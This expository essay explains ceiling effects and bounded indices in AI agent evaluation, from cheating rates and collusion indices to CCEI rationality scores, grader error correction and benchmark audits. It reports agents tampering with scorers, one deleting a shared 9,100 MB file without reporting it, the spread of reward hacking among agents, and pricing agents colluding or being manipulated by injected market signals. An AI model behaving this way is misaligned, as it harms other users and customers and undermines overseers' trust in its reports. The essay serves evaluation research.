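# Ceiling effects in bounded scores of AI agent behaviour

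## What a bounded index is and what its maximum can mean

A ceiling effect occurs when a score is so near the top of its working range that it no longer changes with the thing it measures. Psychologists and survey researchers have dealt with the problem for decades. It now affects the testing of AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks in several steps, such as repairing software or operating a phone app. Testers usually sum up an agent's behaviour as a number within a fixed range, often 0 to 1. Readers then draw conclusions from small changes near one end of that range, or from the lack of any change.

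Such a number is a bounded index. Most of those in use for agents belong to one of these kinds:

- A proportion of runs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.
- A mean of capped ratings. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of game-like environments, an agent earns a rating on each level for using few actions, and the rating cannot exceed 1.15 times the human baseline.
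- A ratio placed between two reference points. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, turns a raw result r into (r − b)/(c − b), where b is a baseline and c a ceiling, and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. Some indices of collusion and of rational choice take their reference points from economic theory.

The caps keep one extreme score from dominating an average. If a human needs 20 actions for a level of *ARC-AGI-3* and an agent finds an exploit that needs 2, an uncapped ratio of 10 would outweigh the other levels' scores in the environment's average. But capping the component scores can also hide a ceiling effect behind a middling average. Suppose an agent is rated out of 5 on ten tasks and gets six 5s and four 2s. The mean is 3.8, well below the maximum, yet improvement on the six tasks rated 5 cannot raise it.

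### Three maxima

The theoretical maximum is the highest value the index's definition allows, which is 1 for a proportion. The reachable maximum is the highest value that a perfect case of the behaviour, such as an agent that cheats on every run when the index is a cheating rate, would get from the actual tasks and graders. The best observed score is the highest value any tested agent has obtained so far. Headroom is the distance from a score to one of these three values, and a headroom figure is of little use unless readers know which one was used.

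The theoretical, reachable and best observed maximums can differ, as an invented example shows. An agent makes 100 runs. In 8 of them, a fault in the test makes passing impossible, because either a file is missing or the grader rejects the correct answer. The agent scores 0.91, which is 9 points below the theoretical maximum of 1 but only 1 point below the reachable maximum of 0.92. If no other agent has done better, 0.91 is also the best observed score, which leaves no headroom by that measure. Someone who looks only at the 9-point gap will expect more progress on this test than the 1 point that is still possible.

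Real benchmarks often mix these three kinds of maximum in ways their scores don't show. Six of the ceilings in *OWE-Bench* are exact theoretical maximums, such as solving every chess puzzle. Another six are estimates of an engineering limit, such as how fast a piece of graphics-processor code can run, so they are guesses at what is reachable. Four more add a margin to the best known result, so they depend on a best observed score. *OWE-Bench* acknowledges that some of these ceilings may be out of reach and that agents may exceed others. A score of 0.9 therefore means different things on different tasks, although the leaderboard puts all the scores on the same scale.

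*UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of real labour-market jobs, includes an explicit parameter for the reachable maximum, p_max. The benchmark uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, which normally approaches 1 as k grows if the agent has some chance on every task. *UpBench* multiplies pass@k by p_max, so that the result approaches p_max instead, because an agent may lack the tools or data a job requires. Its designers also expect stronger agents to have a higher p_max. The parameter therefore depends on both the agent and the test, which makes it looser than the definition above, since a missing data source lowers the limit for every agent, while a missing tool may be the agent's own shortcoming.

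Faulty tasks can distort the bottom of the range as well. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, warn that when test configurations are generated automatically and nobody checks them, many may be impossible and others already solved at the start. The impossible ones lower the reachable maximum below 1. An agent that does nothing can pass the ones already solved, in which case the lowest possible score is above 0.

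### Ceiling effects, floor effects and censored scores

The idea of a ceiling effect comes from tests that are too easy for the people who take them. *Distorted correlations among censored data* (Barchard and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a mathematics problem that most ten-year-olds can solve. The few who already know next year's material get the same full marks as everyone else who solves it, so the marks cannot separate the two groups. A problem that nearly all of them fail produces a floor effect, where the marks cannot separate the children at the bottom. Ceiling effects are common. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) cites a review that found them in at least a quarter of short word-list memory tasks and in at least half of tasks that ask people to remember pairs of words. Surveys produce the same pattern when the highest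 income band has no upper limit, because a household just inside the band gives the same answer as one with ten times its income.

One set of agent runs can show both failures. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-scores the same released runs of ALE-Bench, a collection of 40 programming contests, against two pass marks. With the mark at the level of the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten became indistinguishable, although nearly half of all runs had beaten that human. With the mark at the contest winner's level, 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every problem.

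Statisticians call this loss of information censoring. Wang and Li define it with a floor a, a ceiling b and a true score y*. The recorded score is a when y* is at or below a, b when y* is at or above b, and y* in between. A score censored at the ceiling still shows that the true score is at least b. Truncation is worse, because the record is missing. Barchard and Russell illustrate the difference with graduate school grades. Most students get an A, which censors the differences among them, while rejected applicants have no grades at all.

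A cap stops a score at some value, but the score is censored only if the true value is higher than the cap. Wang and Li's definition excludes a person who drinks no alcohol, whose zero is a true zero, and a learner who has levelled off at their true best performance. Likewise, if an agent passes 100 of 100 runs, its true count of passes is 100. But if passing depends on a running time or a contest score, two agents with the same perfect pass rate may differ greatly in that time or score.

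### Saturation and stagnation

A ceiling effect concerns the relation between one score and what it measures. A related question for leaderboards is whether the top agents still differ from one another. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are also close to the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. Their saturation index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, because most benchmarks have no reliable figure for the reachable maximum. Models that tie at the top are always close to the best observed score, even when that score is low, so the second condition adds little to the first. Akhtar and colleagues say that a tight cluster of low scores does not mean the task is solved, and that saturation and stagnation are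 hard to tell apart in practice.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of software-repair tasks that tests grade as pass or fail. Each of its top ten agents solves 76–80% of the tasks, and Dong and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of them. The scores look stagnant, but together the ten agents solve 91% of the tasks, so the tests accept some solution to at least that many. If the tests would also accept correct solutions to those tasks, the reachable maximum is at least 91%, and an agent at 80% could still gain at least 11 points. A raw score alone doesn't show whether a benchmark is saturated. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) points out that saturation can begin below the nominal ceiling, at a level that depends on which models the testers compare and how.

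### The latent quantity and the logistic curve

People care about a pass rate or a cheating rate mainly because it indicates how capable the agent is or how inclined it is to cheat. That underlying capability or inclination is the latent quantity, which nobody observes directly. In NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, statisticians estimate the capability of 22 language models by fitting a statistical model in which each language model has a capability and each question has a difficulty.

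The usual link between a latent quantity and a proportion is the logistic curve,

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where x is the latent level minus the difficulty of the task and p is the chance of success. The curve is S-shaped. At x = 0 the chance is 0.50. Five equal steps upward from there raise it by 23, 15, 7, 3 and 1 points, so the same real improvement yields less and less as p nears 1. Reading the curve backwards gives the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which turns a proportion into a number without bounds. On that scale the move from 0.50 to 0.60 covers 0.4 units and the move from 0.89 to 0.99 covers 2.5. Both are ten points on a leaderboard, and the second is about six times as large. At exactly 0 or 1 the logit does not exist.

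This kind of ceiling differs from the one in the income band. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, define a ceiling effect as insensitivity to the latent variable, and they distinguish a maximum that cuts scores off abruptly from one that scores approach without reaching. Their model for the gradual kind is velocity in physics, where no addition of speed carries an object past the speed of light. A proportion also approaches its maximum gradually, and it loses sensitivity well before 1. They stress that the curve is a choice, since other strictly increasing functions would also map a bounded range onto an open one. "Six times as large" is therefore true only if the analyst accepts the logistic function.

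The choice of maximum also affects a score's logit. In the example with 8 broken runs, a score of 0.91 has a logit of 2.3 if the curve levels off at 1. If it levels off at 0.92, the right figure is the logit of 0.91/0.92, which is 4.5. The same agent looks either good or close to perfect, depending on the maximum, and readers cannot tell from the score alone which maximum applies.

### Standard error and confidence interval

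All this treats the score as exact, and it never is. An agent that makes the same 100 runs again will get a slightly different result, and so will an agent that meets 100 other tasks of the same kind. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. For a proportion s from n independent runs, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n).

With s = 0.91 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.029, or about 3 points. Four times as many runs would halve it. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 0.85 to 0.97. If testers repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

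The upper end, 0.97, is above the reachable maximum of 0.92 because the formula doesn't account for broken runs. Whether 0.97 is absurd depends on what is being estimated. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. No agent can score above 0.92 on these 100 runs, but a new set of tasks might have few enough broken runs to make 0.97 possible.

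The factor s(1 − s), and with it the standard error, is largest at s = 0.50 and shrinks towards both ends of the scale. *Under my umbrella*, a paper on rating scales, makes the general point that scores clustered at either end of a bounded scale must have a smaller spread. A narrow interval near the top is therefore partly a result of the scale's arithmetic and doesn't prove that the measurement was careful. At 100 passes out of 100, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which understates the real uncertainty.

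### Where the views divide

Psychologists have argued over whether a ceiling hid an effect. In 2008 Schnall reported that people who had first seen words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no such difference. Schnall replied that ratings in the replication were higher overall, with more at the extreme of the ten-point scale, and that this ceiling had hidden the effect. The replicators excluded the extreme ratings and still found no effect. Another analyst fitted a model for censored data and got no significant effect, and a simulation suggested that a standard test would still have had a 70–84% chance of detecting the original difference. Šimkovic and Träuble, who recount the dispute, say the parties' only agreement about ceilings was that the usual tests are unreliable near them. They did not agree on how to show that a ceiling had hidden an effect.

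The same argument applies to the agent at 0.91. Suppose its developer releases a new version and the score doesn't change. The new version may be no better than the old one. It may be much better, with its score limited by the 8 broken runs. Or there may be no broken runs, and the improvement may be real but small on this part of the scale. Half a unit on the logistic curve would add 12 points to an agent at 0.50 but only about 3 to an agent at 0.91, which is roughly one standard error with 100 runs. The developer would need to address the first problem, whoever maintains the test the second, and whoever reports the score the third.

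## The view that a theoretical maximum gives a score its meaning

One view is that a bounded index needs no correction near its ends, because its definition already fixes what each value means. A score of 0 means the behaviour never occurs, 1 means it occurs as much as it can, and 0.91 means it occurs in 91 of every 100 runs. On this view, the score of the agent that stays at 0.91 should be left as it is. The case for this is strongest when somebody has to act on the score, as with cheating rates.

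### Rates and expected harm

In December 2026 Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. A run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

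The table gives eight of the rates. Four of them come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column shows each rate multiplied by 10,000 runs.

| Agent | Cheating rate | Expected cheating runs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 80 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 410 |
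| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 410 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 800 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 1,860 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% | 5,090 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 6,280 |

The expected damage from using one of these agents is r × n × h, where r is the cheating rate, n the number of runs and h the average harm of a run in which the agent cheats. Expected damage is proportional to the rate, so a percentage point matters equally anywhere on the scale, and a prospective user concerned with damage has no reason to stretch one end of it. Cutting a rate from 62.8% to 62.4% prevents 40 cheating runs in 10,000, and so does cutting it from 0.8% to 0.4%, even if the second cut requires a much larger change in the agent's inclination to cheat.

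The raw rate is also the right starting point when a single bad run would be a disaster. If runs are independent and the rate is r, the chance of at least one cheat in n runs is 1 − (1 − r)^n. Over 100 runs, that chance is 55% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 98% for Claude Fable 5.2. An agent near the bottom of the scale can still be too risky for some jobs, and judging that risk requires both the rate and the number of runs.

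Rankings can't give a score its meaning, because they don't show how often a model cheats. GPT-6.2 Astra is first in Gray Swan's list and GPT-6.2 Sol is no lower than fourth, and they differ by 30 cheating runs in 10,000, while Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are neighbours at the bottom and differ by 1,190. A new model with a rate of 0.5% would move Astra to second place even if Astra's behaviour stayed the same. A ranking also has no zero point, so one of the 20 agents would be first even if all of them cheated in more than half their runs. A company that accepts at most one cheating run in 100 can apply its rule to a rate, and by the measured rates it would accept Astra and reject Sol.

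### What the multiplication assumes

The formula needs the rate for the runs the user will make. Because Gray Swan averages over scenarios, a figure of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A user whose work all resembled that scenario should expect 2,000 cheating runs in 10,000, rather than the 80 implied by the table.

How often an agent cheats can also depend on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Some of the agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, yet 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A rate measured on solitary agents may therefore be exact and still mislead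 a user who deploys the same agents in teams.

The harm per cheat can also change. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the consequences could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, since more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage. The count also depends on a detector that misses some cases, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds and NIST presents its figures as detections by a tool.

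These problems are reasons to measure the rate better, in the right scenarios and the right company, and to estimate h separately, but not to rescale the index. The case for taking a cheating rate at face value holds up well as an argument about decisions.

### The collusion index

The two ends of a proportion come from counting. Other indices take their ends from theory, and among AI agents the collusion index is a prominent example. Suppose that several firms let software set their prices. Competition keeps prices low, but firms that stop undercutting one another can all earn more, and they can manage this without exchanging a word, which economists call tacit collusion. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues measured how far pricing algorithms had gone in this direction with the formula

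Δ = (π̄ − πN)/(πM − πN).

Here π̄ is the average profit per firm. πN is the profit per firm at the Nash equilibrium, where no firm could earn more by changing only its own price. πM is the profit per firm at the prices that a single owner of all the firms would choose. Δ is 0 when average profit is at the competitive level and 1 when it is at the joint monopoly level.

Both reference points follow from the demand for the product and the cost of making it. A score of 1 therefore has a clear meaning even if no very collusive agent has been observed, and later agents cannot change the scale. If the view that a theoretical maximum gives a score its meaning holds for any score, it should hold for this one.

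A standard test market makes the index concrete. Two firms each sell a product of quality 2 that costs 1 to make, and customers can also buy nothing, an option with value 0. When both firms charge the price p, each sells

q = 100 · e^((2 − p)/0.25) / (2 · e^((2 − p)/0.25) + 1)

units per round and earns (p − 1)q. The 0.25 is a parameter usually written μ. The smaller it is, the more readily customers switch to the cheaper firm. The Nash price in this market is 1.473, at which each firm earns 22.30, and the monopoly price is 1.925, at which each earns 33.75.

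Now let both firms charge 1.80. Each sells 40.8 units and earns 32.66, so the index is (32.66 − 22.30)/(33.75 − 22.30), or about 0.91. The same formula with prices in place of profits gives (1.80 − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473), or about 0.72. One market, in one state, has two scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Other prices give these results:

| Price of both firms | Profit per firm | Profit index | Price index |
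|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash) | 22.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.60 | 27.2 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 1.70 | 30.4 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1.80 | 32.7 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 1.90 | 33.7 | 0.996 | 0.94 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 33.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.00 | 33.3 | 0.96 | 1.17 |
| 2.05 | 32.6 | 0.90 | 1.28 |

The gap arises because profit is flat at its maximum. A price rise earns the firm more on each unit it sells but drives some customers away. Near the monopoly price these effects almost cancel, so a further rise hardly changes profit. In this market, the profit index at a price p near the monopoly price is roughly 1 − 6(1.925 − p)², so halving the distance to the monopoly price removes three quarters of the remaining shortfall. At a price of 1.80, the firms are 28% of the price range below the monopoly price but only about 9% of the profit range below the monopoly profit.

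This is a ceiling effect in an index whose maximum is exact and can be reached in this market. If a regulator's intervention lowers the price from 1.925 to 1.85, it removes a sixth of the overcharge, but the profit index falls only from 1 to about 0.97. Above the monopoly price, the profit index falls as the price rises. Prices of 1.80 and 2.05 therefore produce nearly the same score, although customers pay 14% more at the higher price.

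The price index keeps moving, but it isn't capped at 1, because a firm can charge more than the monopoly price. Theory fixes the profit and price indices at the same two points, but they differ at every price in between. The profit index is the better measure of how well the firms have done for themselves, while the price index is the better guide to the harm to customers.

### What pricing agents have scored

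Recent papers on pricing agents built on language models use both quantities. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports average prices alongside the profit index. In its experiments, two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model compete in the market above for 300 rounds with each of 20 random seeds. When instructed to maximise profit, the agents reached an average price of 1.669 and a profit index of 0.44. An explicit instruction to collude raised the index to 0.61. The highest index, 0.78, came from an intervention on the model's internal activations and was still 0.22 below the theoretical maximum.

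A profit index near 0 can mean either competition or incompetence. An instruction to avoid collusion lowered the profit index to 0.19 but raised the average price to 1.900. Adding an encyclopaedia's definition of a cartel lowered the index to 0.01 and raised the price to 2.068. By the profit index these agents were almost perfectly competitive, but an index based on price puts them at 0.94 and 1.32. At a steady common price of 1.900 the profit index would have been 0.996, so prices must have varied widely between firms, rounds or runs, with some far too high to earn much. The paper concludes that the agents had become less rational and that both firms and customers were worse off.

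Other experimenters work directly with prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated an earlier GPT-4 experiment by Fish and colleagues with the cheaper model DeepSeek-V3.1 and compared average prices with the Nash and monopoly prices. With a prompt that stressed long-run profitability, 76% of runs ended above the Nash price and about 5% above the monopoly price. Some of the original GPT-4 runs also exceeded the monopoly price. A price index would score runs above the monopoly price higher than 1, while a profit index would score them below 1, the same as less collusive runs.

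The profit index has no fixed lower limit either. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, tested whether a rival could disturb a pricing agent by changing how market information reaches it. Adding one sentence about stagnating demand lowered Gemma-9B's index from −0.15 to −3.84 and Llama-8B's to −3.95. Agents that sell below cost make losses, and the formula does not cut scores off at 0. But the simulation does not accept prices under 0.50, half the unit cost. If both firms charge that minimum and practically every customer buys, the index is about −4.1. Both models were therefore close to a floor created by the simulation's price limit, and a stronger attack could hardly have lowered their scores further.

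Even the upper limit of 1 applies only to the average over firms. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) calculates the index both for the firms' joint profit and for each firm alone. In the example market, a firm that charges 1.60 against a rival at 1.925 scores 1.61 and the rival scores −0.45, while the joint index is 0.58. An average can also hide a change in how firms share the gains. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), one language model rewrote the shared instructions of two pricing agents over three rounds. Total profit did not change significantly, so a joint index would have stayed almost the same, but each agent's profit moved closer to its own monopoly profit and the agents' prices became more stable.

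### An index of consistent choice

Economists also have a bounded index of rationality, in the narrow sense of consistency. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) goes back to work by Afriat in 1973 and is based on purchases. If someone buys bundle x when they could have afforded bundle y, the purchase reveals that they like x at least as much as y. If y was strictly cheaper, they must like x more, assuming they always want more of something. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles, in which a chain of such comparisons ranks x at least as high as y, but y is also revealed to be strictly better than x.

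Afriat's theorem states that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. Most sets of purchases don't satisfy GARP. The CCEI measures how far a set departs from it by relaxing the test, so that a bundle counts as affordable only if it cost no more than a share e of what the person spent. The CCEI is the largest e, between 0 and 1, at which no preference cycles remain.

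*On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2022) gives an example with two budgets, scaled up here to 100 points each. On day one, good A costs 0.5 and good B costs 1, and the consumer buys 40 of A and 80 of B. On day two, the prices are swapped, and the consumer buys 100 of A and none of B. Day two's bundle would have cost 50 on day one, so the first purchase reveals a preference for day one's bundle. Day one's bundle would have cost 80 on day two, so the second purchase reveals the opposite preference. Removing either comparison breaks the cycle. The first holds until e falls to 0.5, but the second no longer holds once e drops below 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8.

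Language models have scored very high on tasks of this kind. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 make sets of 25 decisions, dividing 100 points between two goods at random prices each time. Its average CCEI was between 0.997 and 0.999 in four domains (risk, time, sharing with others, and food), while human subjects averaged 0.963 to 0.985. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested four newer models in two of those domains. On risk, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged 1.000, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.980, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.953.

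Scores so close to 1 leave little room to rank models or detect improvement. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 81 to 95 of every 100 sets of decisions by GPT-3.5 had a CCEI of exactly 1. But these near-perfect scores depended on the wording of the question. When the experimenters stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, with the budgets unchanged, the model's average on the sharing tasks fell from 0.997 to 0.698. Human scores also fell, but by less.

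### Why random choosers can score high

A high CCEI is impressive only if a careless chooser would have scored lower, and that depends on the budgets. If day two had offered the same prices as day one but twice the money, anyone who spent all the money each day would have bought something on day two that they couldn't have afforded on day one. Their choices could not have formed a circle, so every such chooser would have scored 1.

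When budget lines cross, violations are possible but not common. The lines in the example above cross where the consumer buys equal amounts of A and B. A circle requires the consumer to buy less than 66.7 of A on day one, when A is cheap, and less than 66.7 of B on day two, when B is cheap. Someone who picks a random point on each line does each of these a third of the time and both a ninth of the time. Eight in nine random choosers would therefore score a perfect 1, and the average over all of them would be about 0.98. The human subjects in Chen and colleagues' risk tasks also averaged 0.98. The worst possible pair of purchases, all B on day one and all A on day two, scores 0.5, so nobody can score in the bottom half of the scale.

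Adding budgets makes violations easier to detect, since each new budget can cross all the others. The usual check, which Bronars proposed in 1987, is to simulate agents that choose at random and score them. With Chen and colleagues' 25 budgets, 99.9% of random choosers violated GARP, and their scores were lower than those of GPT-3.5 and the human subjects. Wang and colleagues ran a similar simulation, and all four of their models scored higher than the random choosers. These tests can distinguish a consistent chooser from a random one, but distinguishing between two fairly consistent choosers is harder. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that tests with two goods and relatively few budgets limit what the index can detect, and that richer tests are cheap to run on language models. The usable part of the scale runs from a random chooser's score up to 1, so a CCEI is hard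 to interpret without that score.

### The dispute over what a CCEI of 0.8 means

Many empirical papers describe a consumer with a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20% of their income. Echenique objects that a consumer wastes income only if they could have reached some goal for less, and that no utility function can supply this goal, because none explains the purchases. If the goal is simply to own the same two bundles, the waste is 35%, not 20%. The consumer in the example spent 200 points in all, and buying each bundle on the other day would have cost 50 + 80 = 130.

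Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, reply that the index has a precise meaning and is not difficult to interpret. A CCEI of 0.9 means that, under some well-behaved utility function, the consumer could never have saved materially more than 10% on any purchase and been just as well off. It also means that, under every well-behaved utility function, the consumer could have saved about 10% or more on at least one purchase. Echenique had already recommended this kind of wording, from an earlier note by the same two economists, so the parties are close on this point. The index describes the worst purchase under the most favourable utility function, which makes "wasted 20% of income" a bad summary of it.

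Echenique's other criticism concerns comparisons between people, and Polisson and Quah's note does not answer it. Suppose Alice and Bob each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Most people would call Alice more consistent, but at the prices Echenique chooses both have a CCEI of 0.8. A single clash between the two sets of tastes determines the score, and repeating it doesn't lower the score further. An alternative, the Houtman-Maks index, which is the largest share of choices that can be kept without a violation, would give Alice 0.9 and Bob 0.5.

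A consumer with less stable tastes can even get a higher CCEI. In another of Echenique's examples, with four goods, a consumer whose two sets of tastes are 1.28 units apart gets a CCEI of 0.48, while one whose tastes are only 1.02 units apart gets 0.43. If a researcher defines irrationality as instability of taste, then a higher CCEI does not reliably indicate less irrationality. This objection applies to tables that rank language models by their CCEI, at least where the scores are below 1.

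### What a theoretical maximum guarantees

There is a strong argument for taking a maximum score at face value. Andrews argues that because GARP is both necessary and sufficient, a model that satisfies it cannot fail any further test of rationality, in this sense, on the same data. Few benchmarks offer a comparable guarantee. The guarantee has a small exception, because the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. If the consumer in the two-budget example had bought 66.7 of each good on day one, that bundle would have cost exactly 100 on day two. Any reduction in e, however slight, would then remove the circle, so the index would be 1 despite the violation. Andrews proves that such cases have probability 0 when prices are drawn at random, provided that each choice depends only on its own budget and spends all of it.

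An agent can also be perfectly consistent and have terrible aims. One that always spends its whole budget on the same useless good satisfies GARP and scores 1. Andrews accepts this and recommends using the index alongside other tests. Similarly, the maximum of the collusion index shows only that the firms together earned the monopoly profit in the rounds that count, not how they earned it. Lee and Park therefore treat their values as summaries of outcomes and don't take them to imply that any agent intended to collude.

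A perfect score also may not last beyond the test. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained pairs of simple pricing algorithms in the same kind of market until they colluded. When they then matched the algorithms with partners from other training runs or changed the market's parameters, collusion consistently broke down and prices mostly fell back to Nash levels. Although 0 and 1 were as well defined after these changes as before, a high score that was accurate in training poorly predicted the next score.

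## The view that the reachable maximum is lower than the theoretical one

Formulas compute the collusion index from prices and the CCEI from purchases, so nobody has to judge whether a run was good enough. A pass rate depends on that judgement, and the grader can get it wrong, so many people who audit benchmarks suspect that faults in the test cause a plateau below 100%. If so, the first remedy for the agent stuck at 0.91 would be to audit and repair the test.

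### How grader errors narrow the range

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of correct runs that it passes, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of incorrect runs that it fails. Let p be the share of runs that are really correct. The correct runs contribute Se·p to the pass rate. The incorrect runs that slip through contribute (1 − Sp)(1 − p). Together they give

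observed rate = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p).

If every run is correct, p is 1 and the observed rate is Se. If every run is wrong, p is 0 and the observed rate is 1 − Sp. As long as the grader passes correct runs more often than incorrect ones, the observed rate has to lie between these two values. Se is then the reachable maximum, and 1 − Sp is the lowest score an agent can get. Solving the equation for p gives the true rate:

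p = (observed rate + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, proposed in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose that Se is 0.92, Sp is 0.97 and the observed rate is 0.90. The true rate is then 0.87/0.89, or about 0.98, so the agent fails about one run in fifty, although the grader records a failure in one run in ten. The grader also shrinks real differences to 0.89 of their size, the same value as the denominator, so a real gain of 10 points raises the observed rate by only 8.9.

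Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer. With the same grader, an observed rate of 0.95 implies a true rate of 1.03, so either the agent was lucky or the grader accepts more than 92% of this agent's correct runs. The same check works at the bottom of the scale. Gray Swan's detector flagged cheating in 0.8% of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. A detector with a specificity of 0.97 would flag about 3% even for an agent that never cheats, so, chance aside, Gray Swan's detector must clear at least 99.2% of Astra's honest runs.

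### Graders that are language models

When no automatic test can check an answer, testers often ask another language model to judge it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to such judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula. Lee and colleagues' main example is a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and fails only 70% of incorrect ones. Its raw score is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. A model that is right 95% of the time would score 87%. An uncorrected judge therefore tends to overrate weak models and underrate strong ones, which narrows the spread of scores on a leaderboard.

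Se and Sp are unknown in advance, so Lee and colleagues estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both humans and the judge have marked. The confidence interval of the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in these estimates.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier that decides whether comments by different reviewers of scientific papers are similar. In calibration, the classifier correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so Se was 0.871 and Sp 0.968. The share of similar pairs it reports can therefore range only from about 3% to 87%. The floor matters more than the ceiling here, because if 2% of pairs were truly similar, the classifier would report nearly 5%. The calibration set contained no pairs of comments by two human reviewers, and according to the paper it is plausible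 but untested that the error rates carry over to them.

That assumption is the weak point of the method. Suppose two agents are each right in 90% of runs, but one solves problems in unusual ways. The grader passes 92% of the conventional agent's correct runs and 85% of the unusual agent's. With Sp at 0.97 for both, the observed rates are 0.83 and 0.77. Correcting both with the conventional agent's sensitivity gives 0.90 and 0.83, a gap of 7 points between two equally accurate agents.

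In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found much larger differences. Mistral Large judged biology answers from two small models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, and Se + Sp − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. At 0.09, a judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and dividing by that number magnifies any error about elevenfold. In one biology comparison, a correction that used the same calibration for both models gave a high-confidence result that favoured the wrong model. Fiedler recommends measuring Se + Sp − 1 separately for each model before trusting any corrected comparison. This requires more human marking, which removes much of the saving from sharing a calibration.

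### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

The correction needs only two error rates, but it can't repair a test, which requires finding the faulty tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

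At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or human. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced specific implementation details. One test file imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that used another function name failed at once. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

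The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass them, the reachable maximum would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks.

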